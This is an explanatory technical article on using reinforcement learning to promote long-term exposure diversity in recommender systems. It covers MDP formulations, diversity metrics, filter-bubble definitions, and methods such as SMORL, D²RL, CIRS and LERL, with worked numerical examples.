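# Reinforcement learning for long-term exposure diversity in recommender systems

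## Recommendation as a sequence of decisions, and how exposure diversity is measured

A recommender system chooses a few items, such as videos, products or news stories, to show each user from a catalogue too large to look through. Most systems use a model to estimate, from past clicks, purchases or viewing, how likely the user is to respond to each item, and then show the items with the highest estimates. A second approach, dating from around 2000, treats recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent can weigh an item's effect on the user's later behaviour against the chance of an immediate click.

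People tire of repetition, so an agent that plans far enough ahead may vary its recommendations even if its designers never asked for variety. It may also get more reward by recommending a narrow range of items, or by changing what people like. Which of these happens depends heavily on what the designers reward. The results researchers report also depend, more than one would hope, on how they measure variety.

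### Why predicting the next click feeds on itself

Suppose a video site shows a new user ten clips, two of them about cooking, and the user clicks on one of those two. At the next update, the model raises its estimate of the user's interest in cooking, and the site shows six cooking clips out of ten. The user can only click on what the site shows, so the records the model learns from next contain more about cooking and nothing about gardening, which the site never showed.

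Researchers call this a feedback loop. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) described how live systems regularly retrain on data influenced by their own recommendations. They also pointed out that scoring a new recommender by how well it predicts such data favours systems that resemble the logging policy, the earlier recommender whose choices produced the data.

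The loop also runs through the user. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, split it into three causal links: what people engage with affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. Designers control only the first link. The paper found some evidence for each link individually, usually with small or context-dependent effects, but no study that measured all three consistently enough to establish the whole loop. It also expects any such loop to level off eventually, if only because people have limited time and other sources of information.

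It is harder to tell how much narrowing the loop causes than the cooking story suggests, because a decline in variety is not, by itself, evidence against the recommender. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining, starting from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a simulated user takes an item from the recommender's list instead of choosing alone. Under all eight recommenders they tried, each person's consumption became steadily more uneven, even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody took any recommendations. Some of the trend must therefore come from the way the simulated users choose for themselves, since 40% of the items they consider come from their own past favourites and another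 40% from whatever is popular overall. Higher adoption mostly left people with more varied consumption at the end of the run, clearly on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of recommendation as a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, gave the formulation that most later work resembles, and ran it on the Israeli online bookstore Mitos. They credit a 2001 proposal by Bohnenberger and Jameson, who used a hand-coded MDP to guide shoppers around an airport. Their motivating example is an electronics site that can suggest a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of a sale, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. A site that only predicts purchases will suggest the recorder, but the camera may be the better choice because people who buy cameras come back for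 accessories.

An MDP has five parts, and the bookstore gives an instance of each:

- The state is what the agent knows about the user at this moment. At Mitos it was the last few books in the shopping cart, at most three.
- The action is what the agent shows, here a recommended book.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In a first version of the work from 2002, Shani and colleagues assumed that recommending a book multiplies the chance of its sale by a constant above one and lowers the chance of everything else.
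- The reward is a number the agent receives after acting, here the shop's profit on the sale.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against one received now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters has to be part of the state. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with each one shrunk according to its distance:

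$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. With γ = 0.5 it keeps a tenth of one percent. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there on, and it satisfies a recursive equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

In words, a state is worth the reward the agent gets now plus the discounted worth of wherever the user ends up.

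Shani and colleagues tested whether an MDP recommender increased a bookshop's profit. In a simulation built from the shop's own data, the optimal policy earned 118.5 shekels of discounted profit, against 116.1 for a policy that maximized expected profit at each step and 117.0 for one that recommended the likeliest purchase. They concluded that the predictive model alone would do very well. In a live comparison, with customers assigned at random, profit per user session was 28% higher under the MDP than under the predictive model (p = 0.08, one-tailed). A gap of one or two percent in simulation is hard to reconcile with 28% in the shop, and at that significance level a good part of the live difference may be due to chance. The reward in both tests was profit, and they did not measure how varied the recommended books were.

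The formulation has barely changed since then. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) and *RecoMind* (2025), which deals with feeds on large platforms, both start from the same finite, discounted MDP.

### Greedy recommenders, bandits and full reinforcement learning

When γ is 0, only the first term of the return remains. The recommender is then greedy, showing whatever it predicts will bring the highest reward at this step, as an ordinary click predictor does.

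A bandit is a greedy recommender that also experiments. Liu and Li (2021), in *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce*, give the example of a streaming service. The agent observes some context, such as which film genres a customer likes, picks one recent release, and receives a reward of 1 if the customer watches it and 0 if not. The agent doesn't observe what the other releases would have earned, so it has to try items whose appeal is uncertain, which researchers call exploration. *Deep reinforcement learning for search, recommendation, and online advertising* (2018) traces the use of bandits in recommendation to a 2010 system that chose news articles to maximize clicks.

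Exploration widens exposure somewhat, but as a by-product. In the simplest scheme, the agent shows a random item a small fraction of the time. In more sophisticated schemes, it favours items whose estimates are still uncertain, and the extra variety shrinks as the estimates become more certain. In both cases the agent considers only immediate reward, as *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) points out about the common bandit methods.

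A bandit model leaves out the transition, which is the effect of an action on the next state. *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, a survey of 97 papers by Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), uses this difference to distinguish bandit problems from full reinforcement learning. Liu and Li give online shopping as a case that needs full reinforcement learning, because what a shopper does on a product page depends on what the search page showed earlier.

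A full reinforcement learner usually does not know the transition probabilities, and one common method, Q-learning, does without them. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

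The term with γ is what carries later gains back to the earlier action that made them possible.

Systems that use reinforcement learning differ, however, in how far ahead they plan. *RecoMind* aims at long-term engagement within a single session. Petrov and Macdonald (2024), in *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that builds one recommendation list item by item, with a reward that combines accuracy and the dissimilarity of the items in the list. Each step is a position in the list, and the process ends when the list is full. On a dataset of video games, their model matched the diversity of a standard system with a re-ranking stage and was 10% more accurate, but this result is not evidence about what users do on later days.

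### A user who tires of topic A

A toy example shows what planning adds. There are two topics, and the reward for each depends on which one the user saw last:

| Last topic seen | Reward for showing A | Reward for showing B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The user prefers A to B, but finds A less satisfying right after another A, an effect called satiation. In both rows, A gives a higher reward than B, so a greedy agent always shows A and receives 0.6 per step after the first. An agent that alternates between A and B receives 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, an average of 0.65.

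A bandit has the same problem. Even after it has explored enough to estimate all four values in the table accurately, it will still show A in both rows. It will occasionally test B, and the next A will then yield a reward of 0.8, but its update credits that gain to A and none of it to B.

When does planning pay? Take a user who has just seen A. Showing B costs 0.1 now (0.5 instead of 0.6), and it refreshes A, which then pays 0.2 more at the next step (0.8 instead of 0.6). The later gain counts at a discount, so the trade is worth making when 0.2γ > 0.1. The full calculation agrees. Showing A forever is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). Alternating, with B first, is worth (0.5 + 0.8γ)/(1 − γ²), because every two-step cycle pays 0.5 and then 0.8 discounted once. Multiplying both by 1 − γ² gives

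$$0.5 + 0.8\gamma > 0.6 + 0.6\gamma, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > 0.5.$$

At γ = 0.9, alternating is worth 6.42 and staying with A is worth 6.00. But showing A once more and then alternating is worth 6.38, only 0.04 less than alternating immediately. An agent that learns from noisy clicks has to detect this difference, so a long horizon does not guarantee that it will find the alternating policy. The agent also needs the last topic in its state. Without it, the agent has only one state, and no fixed rule for that state can alternate.

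The reward can be changed instead, with γ left at 0, by giving the agent a bonus c whenever it switches topic. After an A, showing B yields 0.5 + c and showing A yields 0.6, so any bonus above 0.1 makes the greedy agent switch. After a B, it switches back because A already had the higher reward without the bonus. The greedy agent therefore alternates between the two topics without planning.

A longer horizon and an explicit diversity reward can thus each produce the same behaviour, and designers can combine them. If they do, the bonus only has to exceed (0.1 − 0.2γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.04 at γ = 0.25.

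Planning produces variety only to the extent that satiation makes variety increase long-term reward. If A's reward after a B were 0.65 instead of 0.8, the trade would need 0.05γ > 0.1, which no discount factor up to 1 satisfies. The outcome therefore depends on how much repetition lowers A's reward, which systems such as *CIRS* (2022) try to learn from data. If repetition made A *more* appealing, a case of preference shift, a long horizon could favour showing A even more. The bonus has the opposite weakness, because it rewards variety whether or not the user wants it. If the user never tires of A, so that its reward is always 0.6, an agent given a bonus of 0.11 will still alternate between A and B, and the user's average satisfaction will fall from 0.6 to 0.55.

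### Four ways to count variety

Variety is easy to see in the toy example, but a catalogue of thousands of items needs a measure of it, and the common measures give conflicting results. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes diversity for one user from diversity across the system, and warns that system-wide diversity is not an average of the per-user values.

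The most common measure of diversity for one user is the average distance between all pairs of items in a list, where distance often runs from 0 for identical items to 1 for unrelated ones. If a list has two similar action films 0.1 apart and a documentary 0.9 away from each, the average is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. Some researchers instead use the smallest distance, here 0.1, which shows that two of the items are nearly the same when the average does not.

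Coverage is the share of all items that appear in at least one recommendation list. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items, in 1,000 niches of ten, and serves 1,000 users. Items in the same niche are 0.1 apart and all others are 0.9 apart. If a system shows every user the same ten items, each from a different niche, the average distance within a list is 0.9, but coverage is only 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If it instead shows each user the ten items of a single niche, with a different niche for each user, the distance falls to 0.1 and coverage rises to 100%. A paper could describe either system as diverse, depending on which measure it used.

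Coverage also has a weakness, because it counts an item that one person saw once as much as an item that everybody saw. Researchers therefore often add the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. When computed over the exposure of every item in the catalogue, it ranges from 0, when all items get equal exposure, to almost 1, when a few items get all of it. The ten-item system scores 0.999. What the index measures depends on which items are included. Barlacchi and colleagues compute each person's Gini index only over the items that person has consumed, so someone who plays the same two songs equally often appears perfectly balanced. They note that for one of their recommenders, a falling index reflected attention shifting among familiar items rather than real exploration.

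Entropy measures how evenly exposure spreads over categories. If a share p of the items belongs to each category, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when everything falls in one category and is highest when all categories have equal shares. Wu and colleagues compare ten recommendations split 8, 1 and 1 over three categories with ten split 4, 3 and 3. The entropies are 0.92 and 1.57 bits, out of a possible 1.58. For this example they compute the Simpson index instead, which is the chance that two items drawn at random share a category, so lower means more diverse. It is 0.62 for the first list and 0.27 for the second, which gives the same ranking as entropy.

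Entropy depends on how the categories are defined. A feed split equally among sport, music and news has an entropy of 1.58 bits, even if all the sport items are about one football club. Suppose each category has four subcategories and the user used to see all twelve equally. If the feed narrows to one subcategory in each category, entropy over subcategories falls from 3.58 bits to 1.58, while entropy over the broad categories stays at 1.58. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites earlier work that found variety across broad categories masking convergence within them.

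None of these measures accounts for order, but satiation depends on it. Sessions that run A A A A B B B B and A B A B A B A B both have an entropy of one bit, yet six of the seven transitions in the first repeat the previous topic, while none in the second do. The closest measure to this count of repeats in the survey by Wu and colleagues averages distance only over items within a few positions of each other. With a window of one, and a distance of 0 within a topic and 1 between topics, the first session scores 0.14 and the second 1. The same problem arises over longer periods. A site that shows a user the same ten dissimilar items five days running gets a high distance score every day, though only ten of the fifty items it showed were distinct.

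The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) re-examined whether recommenders make users more alike. Chaney and colleagues had compared each user with the person whose preferences were most similar according to the algorithm's estimates, which changed over time. *Simulation as Experiment* kept the environment largely the same but matched users by their true preferences, which are known in a simulation. When users were matched by estimated preferences, every recommender made them more alike than an ideal one would, but when they were matched by true preferences, the results did not support that conclusion for every recommender.

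### What "filter bubble" means

Concern about "filter bubbles" motivates much of this research. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term and, in an interview with The Marginalian (2011), described a filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". This definition is hard to test. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, show that Pariser's book used the term for several different concerns. One is that people discover less because they have fewer chance encounters that teach them something. Another is the political concern that personalization feeds people their own opinions and strengthens confirmation bias.

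These two meanings, a narrow range of content and isolation from opposing views, do not imply each other. A feed of only cat videos is extremely narrow, but no opposing view is missing from it. A feed divided equally among politics, economics, sport and science has a category entropy of 2 bits, but every article in it may come from outlets that back the same party.

Recommender papers usually measure content diversity, and *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (2025) observes that the field has traditionally understood the filter bubble as a decline in it. The most usable definition comes from *What are Filter Bubbles Really?* by Michiels and colleagues, which defines a technological filter bubble as a decrease over time in the variety of one person's recommendations, on whatever dimension one chooses to measure. Political viewpoint could be one such dimension,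 but datasets of films or short videos label items by genre, not party position, so in practice researchers count genres. Papers often describe the problem more broadly in their introductions than they measure it. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025), on news recommendation, includes both homogeneous content and the loss of challenging perspectives in its definition of the bubble, and *CIRS* refers to information that conforms to a user's "belief or interest".

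This matters when people use evidence from one debate in the other. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, found little empirical evidence that bubbles exist, and reported that users of search engines and social media seem to have, if anything, a more diverse media diet than non-users. These findings are a serious objection to the political thesis, but they have much less bearing on whether a video app shows one person the same kind of clip all evening.

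Even studies of range differ in what narrows. Albert and colleagues reviewed 40 empirical studies and identified three types of bubble, in what the algorithm shows, in what users do, and in what users come to prefer. The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues belongs to the second type because it tracks consumption. Exposure diversity concerns the first type, what the system shows whether or not anyone clicks, which is the only one of the three that a recommender sets directly.

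## SMORL: rewarding accuracy, diversity and novelty together

In the toy example, a bonus for switching topic made a greedy agent alternate between topics. SMORL (scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning) applies a similar bonus to real shopping data. In *Choosing the Best of Both Worlds*, Stamenković, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2021) trained a recommender on three rewards: one for matching the next click, one for moving away from the last click, and one for suggesting less popular items. Their example is a shopper who has just bought an espresso machine. A system that optimizes only for relevance will probably suggest more coffee machines, although mugs, beans and cleaning equipment would be more useful.

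With all three rewards, the recommender covered more of the catalogue than the same model without reinforcement learning, and predicted clicks slightly better. With the accuracy reward alone, it usually covered less. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, but much weaker evidence about planning, because SMORL gives little weight to future rewards.

### Adding Q-values to a click predictor

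SMORL starts from an ordinary sequence model, which compresses a user's last ten clicks into a list of numbers that serves as the state. A final layer, or head, turns the state into a score for every item in the catalogue. Training raises the score of the item the user clicked next and lowers the scores of the rest. The model then recommends the items with the highest scores.

In *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, Xin, Arapakis and colleagues (2020) added a second head to such a model and trained it by Q-learning. For each item, this head outputs a Q-value, Q(s, a), which estimates the long-term return from recommending that item. They called the method SQN, for self-supervised Q-learning.

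In SQN, the first head makes all the recommendations, because ranking items by Q-value works poorly. Shopping logs record what people clicked, but not what they would have rejected, so Q-learning on these logs estimates values for the clicked items but has no data to lower the values of the thousands of others. The Q-head affects the recommendations only during training. Both heads share the same state, so correcting the Q-head's errors changes the model that produces that state.

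SQN rewards clicks and purchases, so it optimizes only for accuracy. SMORL keeps SQN's architecture but uses three Q-heads, one each for accuracy, diversity and novelty.

### One combined reward by hand

The accuracy reward is 1 for the item the user clicked next. The other two rewards depend on the model's top prediction, which is the item that the first head scores highest.

For the diversity reward, each item has a vector, and the reward is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors of the last click and the top prediction:

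$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{last}} \cdot e_{\text{top}}}{\lVert e_{\text{last}} \rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{top}} \rVert}$$

Stamenković and colleagues took the vectors from a separate click predictor, which they trained beforehand and then froze so that the measure of similarity would not change during SMORL training. Two items therefore count as similar if people click on them in similar sequences, even if they belong to different product categories.

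The novelty reward is 1 if the top prediction lies outside the most popular 10% of items, and 0 otherwise. Popularity is a proxy for familiarity, since a shop can't know what a customer has already seen elsewhere.

Suppose the last click has the vector (1, 0) and the top prediction has (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the diversity reward is 0.4. If the prediction is also an unpopular item, the accuracy, diversity and novelty rewards are 1, 0.4 and 1. With a weight of 1 on each, the combined reward is 2.4. If the top prediction were instead a bestseller with a similarity of 0.9, the combined reward would be 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1.

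Training minimizes a joint loss, which adds the error of the Q-heads to the ordinary click-prediction loss:

$$L = L_{\text{click}} + \alpha \left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \left(\mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}'(s', a^*) - \mathbf{Q}(s, a)\right)\right]^2$$

Each bold letter stands for three numbers, one per objective. **w** contains the weights, and a\* is the item with the highest weighted Q-value in the next state, s′. **Q**′ comes from a second copy of the network, which makes training more stable. If the three Q-values of a\* add up to 2.8 and γ is 0.5, the target is 2.4 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 3.8. If the current estimates add up to 3.5, the error is 0.3, which training reduces by adjusting the network. The factor α sets how strongly the Q-heads influence the shared model.

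### Results on two shopping logs

Stamenković and colleagues used click records from two shopping datasets. RC15 has 200,000 sessions and 26,702 items, and RetailRocket has 195,523 sequences and 70,852 items. They attached SMORL to four existing sequence models and compared each with its plain version and with SQN. The table gives coverage for lists of 20 and the hit rate, which is the share of test clicks for which the clicked item was in the top 20.

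| Data and base model | Coverage: base | Coverage: SQN | Coverage: SMORL | Hit rate: base | Hit rate: SQN | Hit rate: SMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC15, GRU4Rec | 0.594 | 0.536 | 0.633 | 0.458 | 0.474 | 0.479 |
| RC15, Caser | 0.561 | 0.456 | 0.669 | 0.437 | 0.445 | 0.443 |
| RC15, NextItNet | 0.643 | 0.572 | 0.728 | 0.468 | 0.488 | 0.490 |
| RC15, SASRec | 0.679 | 0.576 | 0.716 | 0.505 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
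| RetailRocket, GRU4Rec | 0.663 | 0.576 | 0.735 | 0.308 | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| RetailRocket, Caser | 0.572 | 0.502 | 0.714 | 0.263 | 0.280 | 0.305 |
| RetailRocket, NextItNet | 0.684 | 0.675 | 0.813 | 0.351 | 0.359 | 0.366 |
| RetailRocket, SASRec | 0.715 | 0.625 | 0.748 | 0.357 | 0.380 | 0.403 |

In all eight comparisons, coverage at 20 was lower than the base model's with the accuracy-only reward (SQN) and higher with all three rewards combined (SMORL). For SASRec on RC15, coverage was 0.679 for the base model, 0.576 with SQN and 0.716 with SMORL, while the hit rate barely changed.

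Rewarding accuracy alone, as SQN does, usually narrows the recommendations, but there are exceptions at shorter list lengths. For NextItNet on RetailRocket, SQN slightly increased coverage, from 0.511 to 0.526 for lists of five and from 0.603 to 0.608 for lists of ten. SMORL was usually more accurate than SQN, but SQN had a marginally higher hit rate for Caser on RC15.

The comparison also slightly favours SMORL, because Stamenković and colleagues tuned α for each combination of model and dataset, with best values from 0.75 to 10, whereas Xin and colleagues simply added their two losses.

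Stamenković and colleagues measured repetitiveness for individual users as the average number of times per session that items recur across the recommendation lists. For lists of 20, SMORL reduced it by between 2% and 15% relative to the base models, while coverage rose by between 5% and 25%. For SASRec on RC15, repeats fell only from 49.3 to 48.5 per session. An average session has about six events, each with a list of 20, so close to half of the listed items were still repeats. For SASRec on RetailRocket, SQN cut coverage substantially, so the system drew on fewer items overall, but repetition for individual users was almost unchanged, at about 66 repeats per session.

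Can designers steer the result by changing the weights? Stamenković and colleagues tried this with NextItNet on RetailRocket, giving each objective a weight of either 0 or 1:

- Rewarding only novelty made the recommendations less accurate. Rewarding only diversity did too, but less so.
- Rewarding diversity and novelty together gave the best coverage, with no loss of accuracy relative to the base model.
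- Adding the accuracy reward to either of the others improved accuracy, at some cost in coverage and repetition.

Oddly, the two rewards each reduce accuracy alone but leave it intact when used together, and the paper does not clearly explain why. Its stated aim was to show that designers can control the balance, not to find the best one.

A later test was less encouraging. Woo, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues ran SMORL with equal weights on film ratings from MovieLens, averaging over 50 training runs (*Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Diverse and Novel Recommendations*, 2025). Coverage at 20 was 0.731, against 0.735 for plain GRU4Rec, and the hit rate was 0.099, against 0.103. The test covered only 160 users, and SMORL was a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to tune it. I would not treat this as a refutation, but SMORL's gains on shopping logs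 evidently do not carry over automatically to other data.

### How long-term is SMORL?

Stamenković and colleagues say that their diversity reward encourages variety across a session, not only within one list. But the reward compares only two items, the last click and the top prediction. Suppose the agent alternates between recommending a coffee machine and a garden hose, which have a similarity of 0, and the user clicks on every recommendation. The agent earns the full diversity reward of 1 at every step, although the user sees only two products.

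The horizon is also short. Stamenković and colleagues took γ = 0.5 from Xin and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell when γ was too high and noted that their sequences averaged only six items. The SMORL experiments do not compare the same three rewards at γ = 0 and at higher values, which would test the effect of planning.

A bigger problem is that the next state always comes from the log. If the top prediction was a coffee grinder and the shopper clicked on a mug, the next state contains the mug. The agent gets a diversity reward for the grinder, but no data on what the shopper would have done after seeing it. The agent therefore cannot learn from the term with γ whether a varied recommendation leads to better sessions later.

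SMORL discards the Q-heads once training ends, and the click-prediction head alone makes the recommendations. No term in the loss directly raises an item's score for being unlike the last click. Training the Q-heads to predict the three rewards changes the shared state, and the recommendations become more varied as a side effect. The tables show that this indirect effect can be large, but the deployed system would be a next-click predictor that does no planning. The accuracy test also uses recorded next clicks, which cannot show how users would respond to different recommendations.

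SMORL is best understood as a training method that spreads a click predictor's recommendations over more of the catalogue. This may be useful, but it differs from training an agent to give up immediate relevance for the predicted long-term benefits of variety.

### D²RL: variety in the choice of the set

A recommender can promote diversity without including it in the reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed one such method, D²RL, in *Diversity-Promoting Deep Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Recommendation*, two years before SMORL. Its only reward is the user's feedback. It produces variety by picking items with a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution over sets of items that gives higher probability to sets whose members are both relevant and unlike each other.

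A DPP uses a matrix with a row and a column for every item. The entry for items i and j is the product of their relevance scores and their similarity, and the probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to it. For two items with relevance r₁ and r₂ and cosine similarity c, this is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} r_1^2 & r_1 r_2 c \\ r_1 r_2 c & r_2^2 \end{pmatrix} = r_1^2 r_2^2\,(1 - c^2)$$

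Two action films with a relevance of 1 each and a similarity of 0.9 have a determinant of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. An action film and a documentary with the same relevance but a similarity of 0.1 have a determinant of 0.99, so the DPP is about five times as likely to pick the mixed pair. The two pairs would be equally likely if the second action film had a relevance of about 2.3. Two identical items have a determinant of 0, so the DPP never picks them together.

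The determinant is the squared volume that the items' vectors span. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) explains this and applies the same idea to chatbot answers. For two items, the determinant is the squared area of a parallelogram, which gets thinner as the vectors point in more similar directions.

In D²RL, the agent's action is a vector of tastes, and each item's relevance is the match between this vector and the item's features. D²RL applies an exponential to the relevance scores, with a setting that designers choose to balance relevance against diversity. A fast search then builds a set of five items with a high determinant. The agent can also shift the balance somewhat by shortening the taste vector, which moves all relevance scores closer together and makes dissimilarity count for more. With γ = 0.95, it could in principle learn to do this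 when variety leads to more clicks later.

So D²RL applies its diversity objective to every list it shows, whereas SMORL applies its own only during training. But the determinant compares only the five items in the current list. D²RL removes items it has already shown, but the determinant doesn't prevent it from building very similar sets day after day.

On recorded ratings from the larger of two MovieLens datasets, D²RL gave more accurate and more diverse recommendations than all four baselines at every step. On the smaller dataset, their diversity was comparable to the baselines', and they were sometimes less accurate.

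D²RL's most striking results come from simulated users on the larger dataset, where it beat C²UCB, a bandit with a diversity term, by 76% in precision and 157% in diversity. These figures need a large discount because the simulation assumes that users like variety, which real users may not. It averages a user's predicted preference for an item with the item's average dissimilarity to everything the user interacted with before, using weights that Liu and colleagues drew at random for each user. The user clicks if this weighted average exceeds 0.5. A user who puts 0.2 on preference and 0.8 on dissimilarity will click on a film with a preference of 0.1 and a dissimilarity of 0.9, because 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74.

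### What a weighted sum can miss

SMORL needs someone to choose its weights, and some trade-offs may be out of reach whatever weights they choose. Imagine three policies, scored on accuracy and diversity:

| Policy | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 |
| Wide | 0 | 10 |

No policy beats the middle one on both accuracy and diversity, so a designer might reasonably want it. But if accuracy has weight w and diversity has weight 1 − w, the middle policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. As the designer raises w, the agent uses the wide policy until w reaches 0.5, then switches directly to the narrow one.

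Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, observed this in a standard test problem where a submarine can fetch a small treasure quickly or travel further for a larger one. Q-learning with 11 weightings found only the two extremes of the ten optimal trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of good trade-offs instead of combining the objectives, found nine. However, the test problem is a small grid, and Pareto Q-learning did not work in the larger environment they also tried.

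However, if the agent may randomize, it can flip a coin at the start of each session to choose between the narrow policy and the wide one. On average it then scores 5 on both objectives, which beats the middle policy. Theoretical work, including *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shows more generally that weighted sums can reach every optimal trade-off once policies can be random.

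I doubt that this helps recommenders much. The average of 5 and 5 comes from giving half the users a narrow feed and the other half a wide one, so nobody gets a balanced feed. At w = 0.5, the narrow policy, the wide policy and every mixture of them also score the same, so training does not favor any of them. SMORL always shows the items with the highest scores, so its rankings are not random. Its experiments with weights of 0 and 1 cannot show whether intermediate weights would produce a smooth transition or a jump.

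Weighted sums remain common because they are practical. *MORL-A2C* (2026), which describes a re-ranker that optimizes healthiness, uses fixed weights as a tractable starting point because methods that approximate the whole range of trade-offs are usually infeasible for large catalogues. Weighted sums can also work well. Petrov and Macdonald's list-building model, which trains on one, achieved a better trade-off than standard re-ranking in three of four cases.

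### Learned weights and multiplied rewards

Some recent systems let an algorithm choose the weights. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), the agent's action is to set the weights on the different objectives, and its reward is a single long-term outcome such as user retention. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes an agent at Pinterest that also picks weights and has another setting that staff can change after training to compare trade-offs. Its two rewards both measure engagement, not diversity. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) searches for weights that improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. The search happens outside the model, which makes it easier to add new objectives.

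Learned weights can avoid the main weakness of a fixed bonus. If they are trained to improve retention, diversity gets a high weight only where it keeps people coming back. But if a narrow feed retains people better, the same objective favors setting the diversity weight to zero.

Other designers multiply the rewards. An irrelevant item then earns nothing, whereas in a sum it can still earn reward for being unusual. *D2RLIR* (Baghi, Seyed Motehayeri and colleagues, 2021) multiplied the diversity of a list by its average rating and subtracted a constant, so that poor lists would receive a negative reward.

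The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) applies a product to a language model that writes out its reasoning about a user and then generates several recommendations from it. Each recommendation earns 1 if it matches an item the user really chose and 0 if not, multiplied by a diversity factor that all recommendations from the same reasoning share:

$$\text{diversity factor} = \frac{m - 1}{K - 1}$$

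Here K is the number of recommendations, and m is the number of broad categories they cover. With eight recommendations in three categories, the factor is 2/7, or about 0.29.

Because misses count towards m, the product can reward a varied list with few hits more than a narrower list with many. Eight recommendations in eight categories with one hit earn a total of 1, while eight in two categories with four hits earn 4 × 1/7, or about 0.57. If all eight are hits in the same category, the total is 0. In the report's own tests, the diversity factor improved recall, the share of the user's actual choices that the model found, and the gain was larger for longer lists. Variety helps there by giving the model more chances to be right. The tests do not measure whether users would see a wider range of items over time.

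Woo and colleagues get diversity from a language model's knowledge of films rather than from the reward. The language model picks ten films from 100 random candidates as likely matches for a user. During training, the agent assumes these suggestions are good where there are few ratings, and relies on the ratings where there are many. Llama 3, one of the language models used, covered 98% of the catalogue on its own but had a hit rate at 20 of only about 1%. The agent trained with its suggestions reached 76.7% coverage and a hit rate of 11.0%, both higher than those of GRU4Rec and SMORL in the same test.

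## CIRS and LERL: agents trained on simulated users who tire of repetition

SMORL could not learn how a shopper would respond to a recommendation that was not in the log. A simulated user, a program that returns clicks, ratings or exits in place of a person, avoids this limitation. The agent can try any sequence of items on it and observe the consequences, so by planning ahead it can get more reward from varied recommendations, as in the toy example, without a separate diversity bonus.

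CIRS (counterfactual interactive recommender system) and LERL (LLM-enhanced reinforcement learning) are agents for short-video apps, trained on simulated users who get bored by repetition. In most of their designers' tests, they earned more reward per session than the alternatives. But in both sets of tests, the researchers themselves wrote the rule that repeated categories shorten a session. The results are therefore much better evidence that agents can learn to avoid repetition than that real users reward them for it.

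### Repetition in Kuaishou's viewing logs

CIRS bases its assumption about boredom on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese app that shows short videos one at a time and lets users swipe them away at any moment. The researchers used the histories of 7,176 users for one week in August 2020, which include 34.2 million views of 3.1 million videos. These were heavy users, who averaged about 680 videos a day each. Each video has one to four of 31 category tags, such as sports or food, and the researchers counted two videos as similar if they shared a tag.

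The two measures of satisfaction were the watching ratio, which is viewing time divided by video length, and the time a user spent in the comments section. Both fell as users watched more similar videos within an hour and as the gap since the last similar video got shorter. In the hourly comparison, the average watching ratio stayed between roughly 0.60 and 0.75, so the decline is visible but moderate. Time in the comments averaged around a tenth of a second per view or less. If a typical visit to the comments lasts ten seconds, at most about one view in a hundred included a visit.

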